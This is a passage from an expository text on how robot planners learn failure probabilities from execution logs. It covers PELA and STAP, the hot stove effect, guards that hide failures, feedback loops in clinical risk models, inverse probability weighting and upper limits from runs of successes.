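| Above 75% | Reject this option |

Some rules determine which errand the robot works on, and others determine whether it carries out the next action now. A rule about errands can use only features that are available in advance, such as the time of day. It can't use a sonar reading from somebody's door, because the robot has to drive there to get the reading.

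Haigh tested the task-planning rules in a simulator. In the first experiment, each office door had a 50% chance of being open, and ROGUE recorded a failure whenever the average of the three front sonar readings was below 1.5 metres. From 3,987 events, it learned to reject collecting or delivering an item when the frontmost sonar reading was less than about 1.5 metres. In a sample run, the robot found a door closed, went to collect a fax from another room, and came back to find the first door open. Without another errand to do, the planner would have given up on the plan, because Haigh had not yet added a way for it to wait.

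This experiment shows that ROGUE could learn a working rule from a log, but the test was easy. The failure labels came from the sonar readings, so the tree largely recovered the formula that produced the labels.

The second experiment is more informative because its result was unexpected. All the doors were open between 10:00 and 20:00 and closed at other times, and the robot always visited room 5312 and then room 5316. Haigh expected a tree that used only the time. ROGUE learned to reject errands outside those hours, to within a few minutes, but it also learned to prefer other errands to those in rooms numbered above 5314. During opening hours, it had recorded no failures in 211 visits to room 5312 and 145 failures in 209 visits to room 5316. The simulated robot often stopped several feet from room 5316's door, facing a wall, and recorded the door as closed.

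Haigh traced the problem to the distance the robot had travelled along a featureless corridor, which the log did not include. The learned rule would work for room 5316, but it would also discourage errands to room 5320, which the robot had never visited. A vision program helped the real robot centre itself on the door and considerably reduced these errors.

Converting a rate into a rule also discards information. The 69% failure rate for room 5316 produced a preference for other errands, while a rate of 76% would have ruled the room out. Haigh acknowledges that the planner cannot represent one errand as easier than another when events are scored as 0 or 1, and she sketches a richer score that includes travel time, waiting time and the importance of the user. For the task planner, she presents learned trees, rules and a sample run, but does not report how many errands were completed with and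 without the rules.

ROGUE also applied the method to Xavier's route planner, where it kept the estimates as costs. *Learning Situation-Dependent Costs* (Haigh and Veloso, 1998) describes tests of this version in simulation and with data from the real robot, and reports that it made the planned routes more efficient.

### Choosing objects and settings

The 2005 version of PELA, described in *Machine Learning of Plan Robustness Knowledge About Instances*, executed plans and learned how individual objects behaved. It stored this knowledge as PRODIGY control rules about actions with their slots already filled, and used the rules to choose particular objects in later plans. In the kitchen, such a system could learn to prefer lift(mug-1, handle) to lift(mug-2, handle) after the greasy mug-2 had slipped several times, without being told about the grease.

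Learning about individual objects requires a lot of data. With twelve mugs, two grips and a gripper that may be wet or dry, the robot has 48 failure rates to estimate, and none of them applies to a new mug. In *The PELA Architecture* (2008), Celorrio, Fernández and Borrajo switched to relational learning, which finds rules about objects' properties and relations. A rule about greasy handles covers every mug with a greasy handle, provided the log records grease. The 2008 version also produced action descriptions that many existing planners could use, so PELA no longer depended on PRODIGY.

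The slots of an action may also hold numbers, such as the position and angle of a grasp. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* includes a method called STAP, first published in 2023, that chooses these numbers by predicted success. In one of its tasks, a robot arm must pick up a hook, use it to pull a distant block closer, and pick up the block. Many grasps can lift the hook, but some of them leave the arm unable to reach the block with it. Choosing the best grasp for the first step alone may therefore make the second step impossible.

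STAP starts with a given order of skills and chooses numerical settings for each one. For each skill, a neural network estimates the chance of success from the current state and the proposed settings. The network learns from practice runs that earn a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the expected reward is the probability of success. A second network predicts the state after the skill runs. The planner samples many combinations of settings for the whole sequence, predicts the states in between, multiplies the predicted chances of success, and keeps the combination with the highest product. One version then samples more settings near the best ones and repeats the process.

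On two of the simpler simulated tasks, STAP came close to the success rate of a planner that tried out each candidate in the simulator, and was about 10,000 times faster. A robot that looked only one step ahead also did well on these tasks, so they were not a demanding test of planning. The harder test had nine tasks of four to ten skills, with 100 arrangements of the objects for each. STAP learned each skill separately, but on six of the nine tasks it matched or outperformed a method trained on the task being tested.

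When a planner picks the highest of many predictions, that prediction is likely to be an overestimate. Suppose a robot has tried ten different grasps ten times each, and all of them really work 80% of the time. There is a 68% chance that at least one grasp has a perfect record, and a planner that chooses this grasp because of its record will overestimate its chance of success. Neural networks can make this worse by giving confident predictions for situations unlike those in their training data. STAP can deal with this by discarding the plans whose predictions are most uncertain. In a packing task where some blocks were stacked, tipped over or behind the robot, this filter greatly improved the results. In a task with the hook, the filter slightly reduced the success rate, which was 97% without it.

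The same thesis combines STAP with a language model that proposes the order of skills. The combined system, Text2Motion, succeeded in 82% of a set of tabletop tasks, against 13% for earlier planners based on language models. Those planners also estimated whether the next skill would work, but they chose one skill at a time. The gap is therefore better evidence for assessing the whole sequence before moving, and for Text2Motion's other improvements, than for success estimates themselves.

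### From a log to action costs in PELA

The 2013 version of PELA by Jiménez and colleagues illustrates the whole process from log to plan. PELA first labels every attempt as a success, a repairable failure or a dead end. A standard program called TILDE then builds a decision tree for each action.

For driving in the simulated world of flat tyres, the tree contains a single test, which is whether the destination has a spare tyre:

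| Destination | Successes | Repairable failures | Dead ends | Cost of the drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a spare tyre | 97 | 129 | 0 | 0.845 |
| Has no spare tyre | 62 | 0 | 64 | 999,999,999 |

The first cost, about 0.845, is the negative logarithm of the Laplace estimate of success, (97 + 1) / (226 + 2) = 0.43. The second is a stand-in for infinity that PELA gives to every branch of a tree that contains at least one dead end.

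Without this special treatment, drives to places with no spare would have a cost of only 0.71, from a Laplace estimate of 0.49, and the planner would prefer them. Suppose one route to a goal passes through two places without spares, and another passes through four places with spares. The chance of finishing without a flat is 24% on the first route and 3% on the second. The product rule favours the first because it treats every flat as fatal. But a driver who can change a tyre will eventually get through the second route, while the first carries a 76% chance of being stranded.

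The near-infinite cost is crude because it ignores how often dead ends happen. One broken mug in 10,000 lifts would lead to the same cost as 64 stranded cars in 126 drives, and a planner would then accept almost any detour to avoid the lift. PELA's second output format, for planners that work with probabilities directly, has the same weakness. It gives drives to places without spares a success probability of 0.001, which is a penalty rather than an estimate, since 49% of those drives had succeeded.

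PELA then adds the costs to the original description of the action. The conditions for driving and its intended effects stay the same, so the planner can still find every plan it could find before. Unlike a reject rule, a very large but finite cost leaves a risky plan available as a last resort.

### Did the plans improve?

Jiménez and colleagues tested PELA in six simulated worlds. In each world, the planner attempted each of 15 increasingly difficult problems 30 times. They mainly compared the planner Metric-FF with and without costs learned from 1,000 recorded executions. Both versions replanned whenever something unexpected happened. They also tested a probabilistic planner called GPT, using either the learned trees or the simulator's true probabilities.

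| Simulated world | Dead ends? | Metric-FF, no learning | Metric-FF, learned costs | GPT, learned probabilities | GPT, true probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | No | 443 | 450 | 390 | 390 |
| Slippery-gripper | No | 369 | 450 | 450 | 450 |
| Rovers | No | 450 | 421 | 270 | 270 |
| Openstacks | Yes | 0 | 90 | 300 | 450 |
| Triangle-tireworld | Yes | 5 | 50 | 373 | 304 |
| Satellite | Yes | 0 | 300 | 300 | 420 |

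The gains were largest in the worlds with dead ends. In Satellite, a spacecraft can take a picture without first calibrating its instrument, but doing so may make the goal unreachable. Without learning, the planner skipped calibration to save a step and solved none of the problems, but with learned costs it solved 300. In Openstacks, a factory can set up a machine and make a product in one action instead of two, but the combined action can lead to a dead end. Learning raised the number of Openstacks problems solved from 0 to 90.

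Learned costs can also help where every failure is repairable. In Slippery-gripper, a robot that paints blocks may wet its gripper and then drop things. Drying the gripper takes an extra step, so the planner without learning tended to leave it out and had to keep replanning. Replanning became slow with many blocks, and the planner ran out of time on some problems. With learned costs, it solved all 450 problems, and its total planning time on the solved problems fell from about 36,800 seconds to 4,300.

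In Rovers, by contrast, the learned costs made the results worse. Vehicles on another planet sometimes fail to get from one point to another, but replanning after a failure takes little computation, so finding a more reliable route took more effort than it saved. The number of solved problems fell from 450 to 421, and planning time on the solved problems rose about twelvefold, to roughly 350,000 seconds. This resembles the earlier example in which the shorter plan won because failures were harmless.

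The choice of planner mattered as much as the learning. The planner GPT solved 300 Openstacks problems using the learned trees, while Metric-FF solved only 90 using the same trees. Metric-FF did much better than GPT in Rovers. In Triangle-tireworld, a version of the flat-tyre world where the shortest route is never the safest, GPT solved more problems with learned probabilities than with the true ones. The number of solved problems is therefore a poor measure of how accurate the probabilities were.

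Jiménez and colleagues chose worlds in which the shortest plan was not the most reliable, creating several by adding risky shortcuts to standard planning problems. This was a sensible way to test whether PELA could learn to avoid such shortcuts, but PELA would gain less on a typical set of problems. If the shortest plan is also the safest, a planner that ignores probabilities will find it sooner. The researchers note that one such planner, FF-replan, had the best overall results in the probabilistic contests of the International Planning Competition in 2004 and 2006. They also tested PELA only in simulation, with complete and correct information about the state of the world.

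### What the planners left untested

Jiménez and colleagues also examined how the choice of actions during learning affects the record. They collected data using Metric-FF, another planner called LPG, random actions, and a mixture in which LPG chose 75% of the actions and the rest were random. They compared the learned success probabilities with the true ones over 1,000 test states in each world.

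The planners preferred short plans, which left gaps in the record. In Slippery-gripper, they skipped drying the gripper, so they gathered less varied evidence about wet and dry grippers and learned more slowly. In Openstacks, they kept choosing the risky combined action and never tried the safer way of making products. In Triangle-tireworld, Metric-FF always followed the shortest route, which has no spare tyres, so it learned little about places that have them.

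The random method missed different actions from the ones the planners missed. A rover can send data back only after driving to the right place and taking a sample, and a robot acting at random almost never does these things in the right order. If it has 20 possible actions at each step, the chance of picking four particular ones in a row is 1 in 160,000. In Satellite, the random method tried calibration, which the planners skipped, but never took a picture, because that requires first switching on the right instrument and turning the spacecraft in the right direction.

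Mixing planned and random actions helped in several worlds, since the planner could reach actions that need preparation and the random steps added variety. For Satellite, the researchers found that changing the training goals also worked. The standard goals are always to have a picture or to point in a certain direction, so a planner has no reason to calibrate. When the researchers made calibration a possible goal, the planners tried it and the learned probabilities became more accurate.

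In the final experiment, PELA used its new estimates to choose the next actions, as a working robot would. It updated its costs after every 50 actions, and the researchers tested each update on 30 problems. They compared five values of epsilon, which in PELA is the share of actions the planner chooses, with the rest chosen at random. In most work on learning, epsilon is the random share instead.

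In Openstacks, all five settings solved all 30 problems, while the planner without learning solved none. The paper reports the Satellite results inconsistently. In its table of results, the setting with 75% planned actions solved all 30 problems and the other four solved none. In the text, the successful setting is instead the one in which the planner chose every action. The table of results is probably right, because it matches the paper's table of computing times. If so, the planner needed some random actions to learn enough about Satellite, whereas the text implies it did best without any.

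The fully random setting solved two of the 30 Triangle-tireworld problems, the setting with equal shares of planned and random actions solved one, and the other three solved none. GPT with the true probabilities solved 15. Part of the gap may come from the planner, since Metric-FF doesn't guarantee the best plan even when its costs are right. But when the planner chose every action, the log contained only drives along the shortest routes, so it held no evidence that places with spare tyres are safer. A tree built from such a log would give every drive the same near-infinite cost, and the shortest route would still have the lowest total cost.

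## Why does preventing failures distort the estimate of how often they happen?

A planner that acts on its failure estimates changes the record it will use for later estimates. It avoids actions that have failed, so it gathers no more evidence about them and tends to overestimate how often they fail. Guards turn would-be failures into successes, which makes an action look safer than it would be without the guard. A robot controlled by a neural network may also forget its old failures once new ones stop arriving, which makes failures look too rare. Because these errors run in opposite directions, no single correction will remove them all.

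Jiménez, who worked on PELA, warned in *Learning actions success patterns from execution* (2007) that learning how actions behave in the real world takes extensive exploration, which can be inefficient and even dangerous.

### Why an unlucky action gets no second chance

Suppose many kitchen robots learn a new way of lifting a cup, and the lift's true failure rate is 20%. Each robot tries the lift once, then continues only while its Laplace estimate of the success rate is at least 0.6.

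If the first lift fails, the estimate is 1/3 and the robot gives up. This happens to 20% of the robots. If the first lift works, the estimate is 2/3 and the robot tries again. If the second lift then fails, the estimate drops to 2/4 and the robot gives up. This happens to another 0.8 × 0.2 = 16%. Within two attempts, 36% of the robots have abandoned a lift that works four times out of five and easily meets their standard. Robots that start with two successes are less likely to give up, but some fail often enough later to do so. In the long run, about 46% of the robots abandon the lift.

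A robot that gave up after one attempt estimates the failure probability at 67%, and one that gave up after two estimates it at 50%. Neither will try again, so neither will collect the evidence that would lower its estimate. Early successes don't cause a lasting error, because the robot keeps trying. If the lift really failed 60% of the time, 40% of the robots would succeed at first and continue, but later attempts would correct their estimates and all of them would eventually stop.

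Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the *hot stove effect*. The name recalls Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid and afterwards would not sit on a cold one either. A learner that repeats what worked and drops what didn't will seem to avoid risk and resist change, even if it has no dislike of risk. Denrell and March used this to explain why people and organisations seem to behave this way, which is usually attributed to temperament and culture. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell later extended the theory to learners that try a disappointing option less often but don't drop it.

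A slip in Jiménez's 2007 paper illustrates the asymmetry. In the learned rules, picking up a block works 80% of the time with a dry gripper and 20% with a wet one, but the action description printed for the planner swaps the two figures. A planner using that description would prefer a wet gripper. If it kept updating its estimates, a few dropped blocks would correct the wet gripper's figure. The dry gripper's figure would stay wrong, because the planner wouldn't try a dry gripper until its estimate for the wet one fell below 20%.

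The effect does not depend on the 0.6 threshold. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved that under many rules for choosing what to try next, the average result recorded for each option is, in expectation, no higher than its true mean. The rule has to meet two conditions:

- If it picks an option that has a poor record, it would also have picked that option with a better record of the same length, other things being equal.
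- If it passes over an option, that option's past results make no difference to which of the others it picks.

The average of an option's results is unbiased only if the number of times the learner tries the option does not depend on those results. If a success is scored as 1 and a failure as 0, an average that is too low overestimates the failure rate.

Nie and colleagues give exact formulas for a very small case. In kitchen terms, a robot lifts one cup by the rim and one by the handle, then makes a third lift with the grip that did better, choosing the rim if they tie. If the rim really works with probability r and the handle with probability h, the rim's recorded success rate is too low by an average of

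½ × r × (1 − r) × h

When both grips work 80% of the time, the rim appears to fail 26.4% of the time instead of 20%, an error of 6.4 percentage points. The error arises when the rim fails on its first try and the handle works, because the robot then never tries the rim again. The error for the handle is only 1.6 points. The handle rarely gets a second try whatever happens on its first, so its number of tries depends less on that first result.

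The rule for choosing options affects how long the bias lasts. In simulations with three options and 500 rounds, Nie and colleagues compared a greedy rule, which always picks the option with the best average so far, with a rule that gives extra credit to rarely tried options. The bias in the best option's average soon faded under the second rule, but levelled off and persisted under the greedy one. The averages of the inferior options could stay too low under both rules.

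Averaged over many robots, any particular grasp looks worse than it is. This is consistent with the earlier example of ten equally good grasps, where the one with the best record is probably overrated, because that example is about whichever grasp happens to top one robot's list.

Pooling the robots' logs removes much of the problem. Of 100 robots that make up to two attempts each, 20 stop after one lift and 80 make two. That gives 180 lifts and 36 failures, a failure rate of exactly 20%. Averaging the robots' separate failure rates would give 28%. The pooled count works only if it includes the robots that stopped, and only while each robot decides from its own log whether to continue. If the whole fleet decides from the shared log, an unlucky start can make every robot stop attempting the lift at once.

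PELA gives dead ends a near-infinite penalty. This is a very strict version of the robots' rule, since a single dead end can be enough to end the trials.

### How a guard hides failures

Suppose the robot keeps using the lift with the slip monitor from the earlier example running. Out of 1,000 lifts, 100 would fail without the monitor. The monitor prevents 90 of these failures, and the robot logs those lifts as successes. The log therefore contains ten failures in 1,000 lifts, a rate of 1%. If the owner concludes that the lift is reliable and removes the monitor, the rate returns to 10%.

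The owner would not have discovered the risk from a larger log. With a uniform prior, ten failures in 1,000 lifts give a 95% interval from about 0.5% to just under 2%. More lifts would only narrow the interval around 1%, the failure rate with the monitor running. A better monitor would make the log more misleading. If it prevented 99 of the 100 failures that would otherwise occur, the log would show a rate of 0.1%, and the monitor would look even less necessary.

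A guard that halts an action causes a different kind of error, because the log has no outcome for that attempt. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the *selective-labels problem* in research on bail decisions. A court can observe whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge released that defendant, and the judge may have based that decision on information that is not in the file.

Suppose a person watches 100 mug lifts that look identical in the log. Twenty involve greasy mugs, which slip 80% of the time, and 80 involve clean mugs, which slip 5% of the time. Without help, 16 greasy mugs and 4 clean ones would slip, a failure rate of 20%. The person can see the grease and stops all 20 greasy lifts, so the log contains 4 failures in 80 completed lifts, or 5%. Recording more lifts this way will not reveal how often greasy mugs slip, and neither will sorting the lifts by their logged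 features, because the log doesn't include grease.

Differences between decision-makers can help fill in the missing outcomes. Some judges release more defendants than others, so Lakkaraju and colleagues used the lenient judges' records to see outcomes for people whom a strict judge would have jailed. A kitchen with one cautious and one relaxed supervisor would allow a similar comparison, provided the two watched similar lifts.

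### The same problem in hospitals

Medical researchers have studied this conflict more closely than roboticists have, because hospitals use risk scores to decide whom to treat and then update the scores from the patients' records. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019), in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, pointed out that the more a model and the treatments it prompts improve outcomes, the faster the model will appear to deteriorate. If doctors treat every patient whom the model flags as likely to go into shock, and the treatment works, few of those patients go into shock, so the model appears to raise false alarms.

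Refitting the model to the new data can turn this apparent error into a real one. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with flu vaccination. A high risk of flu leads to widespread vaccination, flu becomes rare, and a risk estimate based on the vaccinated population suggests that nobody needs the vaccine.

Liley and colleagues also analysed what happens when people repeat the update many times. Each new score estimates the risk under the treatment that the previous score prompted. Suppose the robot's owner switches the slip monitor on whenever last month's failure rate was above 5%. The first month's log shows a 10% failure rate, so the owner switches the monitor on. The second month's log shows 1%, so the owner switches it off, and the rate returns to 10% in the third month. They proved that scores end up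 alternating between two values like this if the response to them is strong enough, meaning that, near the value where prediction and outcome would agree, raising the predicted risk by one point lowers the actual risk by at least one point.

When the response is weaker, the scores can settle, but at a misleading value. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, describe a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. The score might settle at 30%, because that score prompts a mild treatment that brings the actual risk to 30%. The score then correctly predicts the risk under mild treatment, but the patient gets less treatment than a 50% risk would call for.

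In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) measured how preventing bad outcomes damages models that predict them, using a simulation based on the records of 130,000 patients from two hospital systems. For one test, they divided intensive-care records into ten periods, trained a model to predict deaths in one period, and simulated its use in the next. Whenever a correct prediction of death led to effective treatment, they changed the recorded death to survival. They then retrained the model on the altered records.

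One round of retraining made the model worse even when treatment prevented only 5% of the correctly predicted deaths. With the model's threshold set to catch 90% of deaths, the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged fell from 44% to 27%. Most of the loss came in the first one or two rounds, and the retrained models tended to underestimate risk.

Prevention causes only part of this loss. The simulation also changed 1% of the correctly predicted survivals into deaths, to represent patients whom doctors neglected because the model had rated them safe. Survivors greatly outnumber deaths in such records, so this change may have altered about as many entries as the first. The result is therefore stronger evidence that a few changed outcomes can spoil retraining than of how much successful treatment alone harms it.

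Preventing one kind of failure can also spoil the data for predicting another. In a second test, Vaid and colleagues simulated a hospital that used a model to prevent acute kidney injury, then trained a new model to predict death. Of 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 followed a kidney injury. When half of the correct kidney predictions led to effective treatment, 185 of these deaths disappeared from the record, and the new model became noticeably worse at identifying patients who would die. It also overestimated risk, although one would expect a record with fewer deaths to produce underestimates. The direction of the error is therefore hard to predict in a complicated system. On a robot, a monitor that prevents bad lifts could similarly affect the record for carrying by changing how securely the robot holds the cups it carries.

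A prediction can produce the evidence that seems to confirm it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that gives a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance of survival. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, only to patients with a predicted chance of at least 10%. Patients like this one go without the machine and die, and the retrained model puts their chance of survival at 0%. This resembles the hot stove effect, except that new data keep arriving. Those data only cover how these patients do without the machine, so they can't show whether it would have helped.

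### Forgetting what failure looks like

A table of counts keeps its old failures unless somebody discounts or deletes them. A neural network instead stores what it has learned in numbers that training keeps changing, so it can lose lessons that stop appearing in the training data. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*.

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) studies the consequences for learners that improve by trial and reward, using the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates how much future reward each action will bring. A DQN usually trains on samples from a store of recent experience. Once it behaves well, failures drop out of the store, the network gradually stops predicting low reward for the actions that cause them, and it starts failing again. The title compares this cycle to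 the Greek myth of Sisyphus, who had to keep pushing a boulder uphill because it always rolled back down.

Keeping every experience doesn't solve the problem if all of them are equally likely to be sampled for training. Suppose ten falls occur early in training and the store later grows to a million experiences. If the network trains on batches of 32, about one batch in 3,000 would include a fall.

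The researchers designed a simple game, Adventure Seeker, to expose this weakness. A player starts somewhere in the middle half of a hill that rises to the right. Each turn, it steps left or right, with some random variation, and earns more reward the higher it stands. If it goes past either edge, it falls and the game ends. The simple solution is to go right until close to the top edge, then go left. The DQN soon learned to avoid falling, but as training continued, it began always moving right and fell again. On the standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, it settled into a constant rate of failures.

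To fix this, Lipton and colleagues added a second network, the *fear model*, which estimates the chance of a catastrophe within a set number of steps. Whenever a catastrophe happens, the program puts the last few states before it into a "danger" store and the earlier states of that run into a "safe" store. The fear model trains on equal numbers from each, so dangerous examples never become rare in its training data. The program then lowers the value that the DQN assigns to approaching a dangerous state, subtracting a penalty proportional to the fear model's output.

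In Adventure Seeker, every learner with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. Results on three Atari games were mixed. In Asteroids, the fear model raised scores and reduced lost lives. In Freeway, the ordinary DQN scored nothing in the time allowed, while the learner with a fear model made rapid progress. In Seaquest, the score rose but the rate of lost lives stayed about the same.

Showing the DQN its past catastrophes more often did not help, so the gain came from labelling the states that lead up to a catastrophe. Labelling the last twenty steps worked better than labelling the last five, because with only five steps left it was often too late to save the pole.

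The fear model outputs a score between 0 and 1, but this score is not the probability of failure. The network is trained on equal numbers of safe and dangerous states, so its scores overstate the danger when fewer than half of the states a robot meets are dangerous. If only 1% are dangerous, a score of 0.5 corresponds to about a 1% chance of danger, and a score of 0.9 to about 8%. The scores can still be used to steer a robot away from danger, but a planner would have to convert them before using them as frequencies.

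These experiments are old, and DQNs are no longer the leading method, but research on fear-like signals has continued. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) draws on later fear-based reward schemes and on psychological studies of how people acquire and lose fears.

### Can better records undo the distortion?

The simplest fix is to keep old failures permanently. This works against forgetting, as the danger store shows, but it doesn't account for failures that a guard prevented, because they were never recorded. It also doesn't help a robot that gave up after one unlucky lift, since that robot already remembers its failure and needs more attempts. Estimating how often failures happen also requires a count of the attempts that produced them, because stored failures alone only show what failure looks like.

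Another response is to log every intervention. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, which describes the published version of the hospital study, recommends that health systems track every patient whose care a prediction has affected. In the robot's case, the monitor would log each time it tightened the grip.

Such notes show that the 1% figure is unreliable, but they don't give the correct one. Suppose the monitor stepped in on 150 of the 1,000 lifts. Ninety of those would have failed and 60 were false alarms, but the log doesn't record which were which. Judging from the log, the unassisted failure rate could be anything from 1%, if all 150 were false alarms, to 16%, if none were. Removing the 150 lifts leaves ten failures in 850, or 1.2%, still far below the true rate of 10%. Vaid and colleagues tested similar remedies, marking the treated patients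 in the data or leaving them out, and found that neither fully restored the models' performance. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues add that in medicine, even when a treatment is recorded, it is often unclear how much the score influenced the decision to give it.

A more ambitious method, *inverse probability weighting*, uses the attempts that the guard left alone to stand in for those it did not. Balcarcel and colleagues list it among the techniques for predicting what would happen under a given treatment. Let q be the chance that the guard steps in, given everything known about the attempt, and let Y be 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The estimated unassisted failure rate over n attempts is

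(1/n) × the sum of Y / (1 − q) over the attempts without an intervention

If the guard leaves only one in five attempts of a certain kind alone, each of those counts five times.

Suppose a supervisor decides before each of 1,000 lifts whether to help, and helps with 10% of lifts when the gripper is dry and 80% when it is wet. Without help, 5% of lifts with a dry gripper would fail, and 30% with a wet one.

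| Gripper | Lifts | Chance of help (q) | Lifts without help | Failures without help | Weight, 1/(1 − q) | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 800 | 0.1 | 720 | 36 | 1.11 | 40 |
| Wet | 200 | 0.8 | 40 | 12 | 5 | 60 |

The raw failure rate among the lifts without help is 48/760, or 6.3%. Weighting raises it to 100/1,000, or 10%, which is correct.

The method becomes unreliable as q approaches 1. If the supervisor helped with 98% of the wet lifts, only four without help would remain, and each would count 50 times. One failure more or less would then move the overall estimate by five percentage points. At q = 1 the formula fails, because there are no wet lifts without help and their weight would be 1/0. A program that skipped the missing group would report 40/1,000, or 4%, without showing an error. More data can't fix this, because every new wet lift would also have help.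 Liley and colleagues describe the same limit for hospitals, where nobody can observe what would have happened without a risk score once everyone's care takes account of it.

This is a serious limitation for robots, because most automatic guards follow fixed rules. A monitor that always tightens the grip when it detects a slip has q = 1 for those slips. A human supervisor is less predictable, but then q has to be estimated, and the estimate will be wrong if the supervisor reacts to something the log leaves out, such as grease.

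### Leaving some runs unguarded at random

The remaining option is to collect the missing evidence deliberately, by letting some lifts go ahead without the monitor. If a random 5% of the 1,000 lifts do so, about five of those 50 will fail, which gives an estimate near the true rate of 10%. In the formula, q is now at most 0.95, and each unguarded lift counts 20 times.

The drawback is that the monitor would have prevented about 4.5 of the five failures. Five failures in 50 lifts give a 95% interval for the failure rate of about 4% to 21%, which is enough to reject the 1% in the log but not to distinguish a rate of 5% from one of 20%. For rarer failures, 50 lifts would reveal very little.

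The unguarded lifts have to be chosen at random. If the supervisor switches the monitor off only when a lift looks easy, the unguarded lifts will fail less often than lifts in general. The share of lifts left unguarded can differ between situations, as long as the log records it. A robot might leave 20% of its lifts of empty plastic cups unguarded and 1% of its lifts of full mugs, and the weights would correct for the difference.

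For clinical risk scores, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose a *holdout set*, a randomly chosen group of patients whose doctors don't see the score and treat them according to ordinary good practice. Statisticians then fit the next score to this group alone. The best size for the holdout set is intermediate, because a small set produces a poor score for everybody else and a large one denies too many people the benefit of the score.

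Their example is pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. For a score that would be refitted after five years and about 400,000 pregnancies, two methods of calculation gave best holdout sizes of 10,271 and 13,313, each roughly 3% of the total. Expected cases differed by only eight out of about 8,170 between the two sizes, so the exact size hardly mattered. These figures rest partly on synthetic data, because the original records were not public.

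They also proved more generally that the total cost of using a holdout set grows more slowly than the population if the true risks drift over time and a more accurate score leads to better outcomes. Under the same conditions, the total cost of never updating the score, or of updating it on treated patients, grows at least in proportion to the population. Under common conditions, the best holdout size grows with the square root of the population, so a hundred times as many patients would need a holdout group only ten times as large. A manufacturer with a large fleet of similar robots could therefore learn the unassisted failure rate at a much smaller cost per robot than the owner of a single one.

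The argument depends on patients coming to only limited harm when they go without the score, and Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't true in some settings. They consider holdout sets easier to justify for conditions such as tooth decay than for life-threatening ones. Patients in the holdout set also still receive ordinary care. The equivalent for a robot would be to switch off only the guard under study and leave the emergency stop working.

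### When the conflict is mild

If failures do little harm, there is little conflict between preventing them and learning how often they happen. A robot that scatters a few lentils can sweep them up, so its owner can leave the guard off for half of the runs and let the robot keep trying actions that went badly at first. The owner gets the evidence with little trouble, and a wrong estimate does little harm in the meantime.

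Preventing failures also interferes less with learning when the planner only needs to rank actions by how often they fail. If two grips would fail 10% and 20% of the time without the monitor, and the monitor prevents 90% of each grip's failures, the log will show failure rates of 1% and 2%. Both are far below the unassisted rates, but their order is right. As a related exception, Balcarcel and colleagues say that models that only assess or rank patients' risk may not need the more elaborate causal methods, as long as their output doesn't influence treatment.

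Ranking options by their logged failure rates is reliable only if the monitor prevents a similar share of failures for each option. In the invented kitchen figures, a wet gripper fails 50% of the time at the rim and 12% at the handle. Suppose the monitor detects and prevents 98% of the slips at the rim but only half of those at the handle. The log will then show failure rates of 1% for the rim and 6% for the handle, even though the rim is the better choice only while the monitor is running and is far worse without it.

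## What can be concluded when the record holds few failures or none?

Even a record that no guard has distorted may contain few failures or none. Such a record gives only an upper limit on the failure probability, and lowering that limit takes many runs. Near misses and unusual behaviour during successful runs also offer some evidence, but estimating a failure probability from them requires extra assumptions or actual failures.

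### The limit after a run of successes

Suppose the kitchen robot has lifted cups by the handle n times without a failure. If each lift fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the limit is close to 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

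| Successes in a row | 95% upper limit on the failure probability |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Each failure makes the test longer. Showing that the failure probability is below 1% takes about 300 runs with no failures, 473 with one and 628 with two. The team can't leave a failure out of the count. If it repairs the robot and starts again, the earlier successes no longer count in full, because the repair changed the robot.

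The formula also assumes independent runs. Suppose the 300 lifts consist of ten lifts of each of 30 mugs, and whether a lift fails depends entirely on the mug. The record then contains only 30 independent results, and the limit is 9.5% instead of 1%.

### How the prior changes the answer

The 95% limit describes how surprising the record would be if the failure probability were higher. To work out how plausible each failure probability is, we also need a prior. With the uniform prior and the Beta updating described earlier, 300 successes give a 95% chance that the failure probability is below 0.99%, which is almost the same limit. Other priors lead to very different conclusions from the same 300 lifts:

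| Belief before the first lift | Estimated failure probability | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Every failure probability is equally plausible | 0.33% | 0.99% |
| As if the robot had already failed in 10 of 100 lifts | 2.5% | 3.9% |
| As if the robot had already failed in 1 of 1,000 lifts | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| A 50% chance that the lift never fails, otherwise uniform | 0.001% | 0% |

The last estimate is about 300 times lower than the first. The whole difference comes from the assumption that the lift may be perfect, and 300 lifts can't distinguish a perfect lift from one that fails once in 10,000 attempts. In the third row, the prior alone gave a limit of 0.30%, so the new lifts contributed little. That prior is reasonable if it comes from a thousand real lifts with a similar gripper, but much less so if it only expresses an engineer's confidence.

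### Comparing two actions that rarely fail

A planner choosing between two grips needs to know which one fails less often. A standard formula gives the number of runs needed for each grip:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

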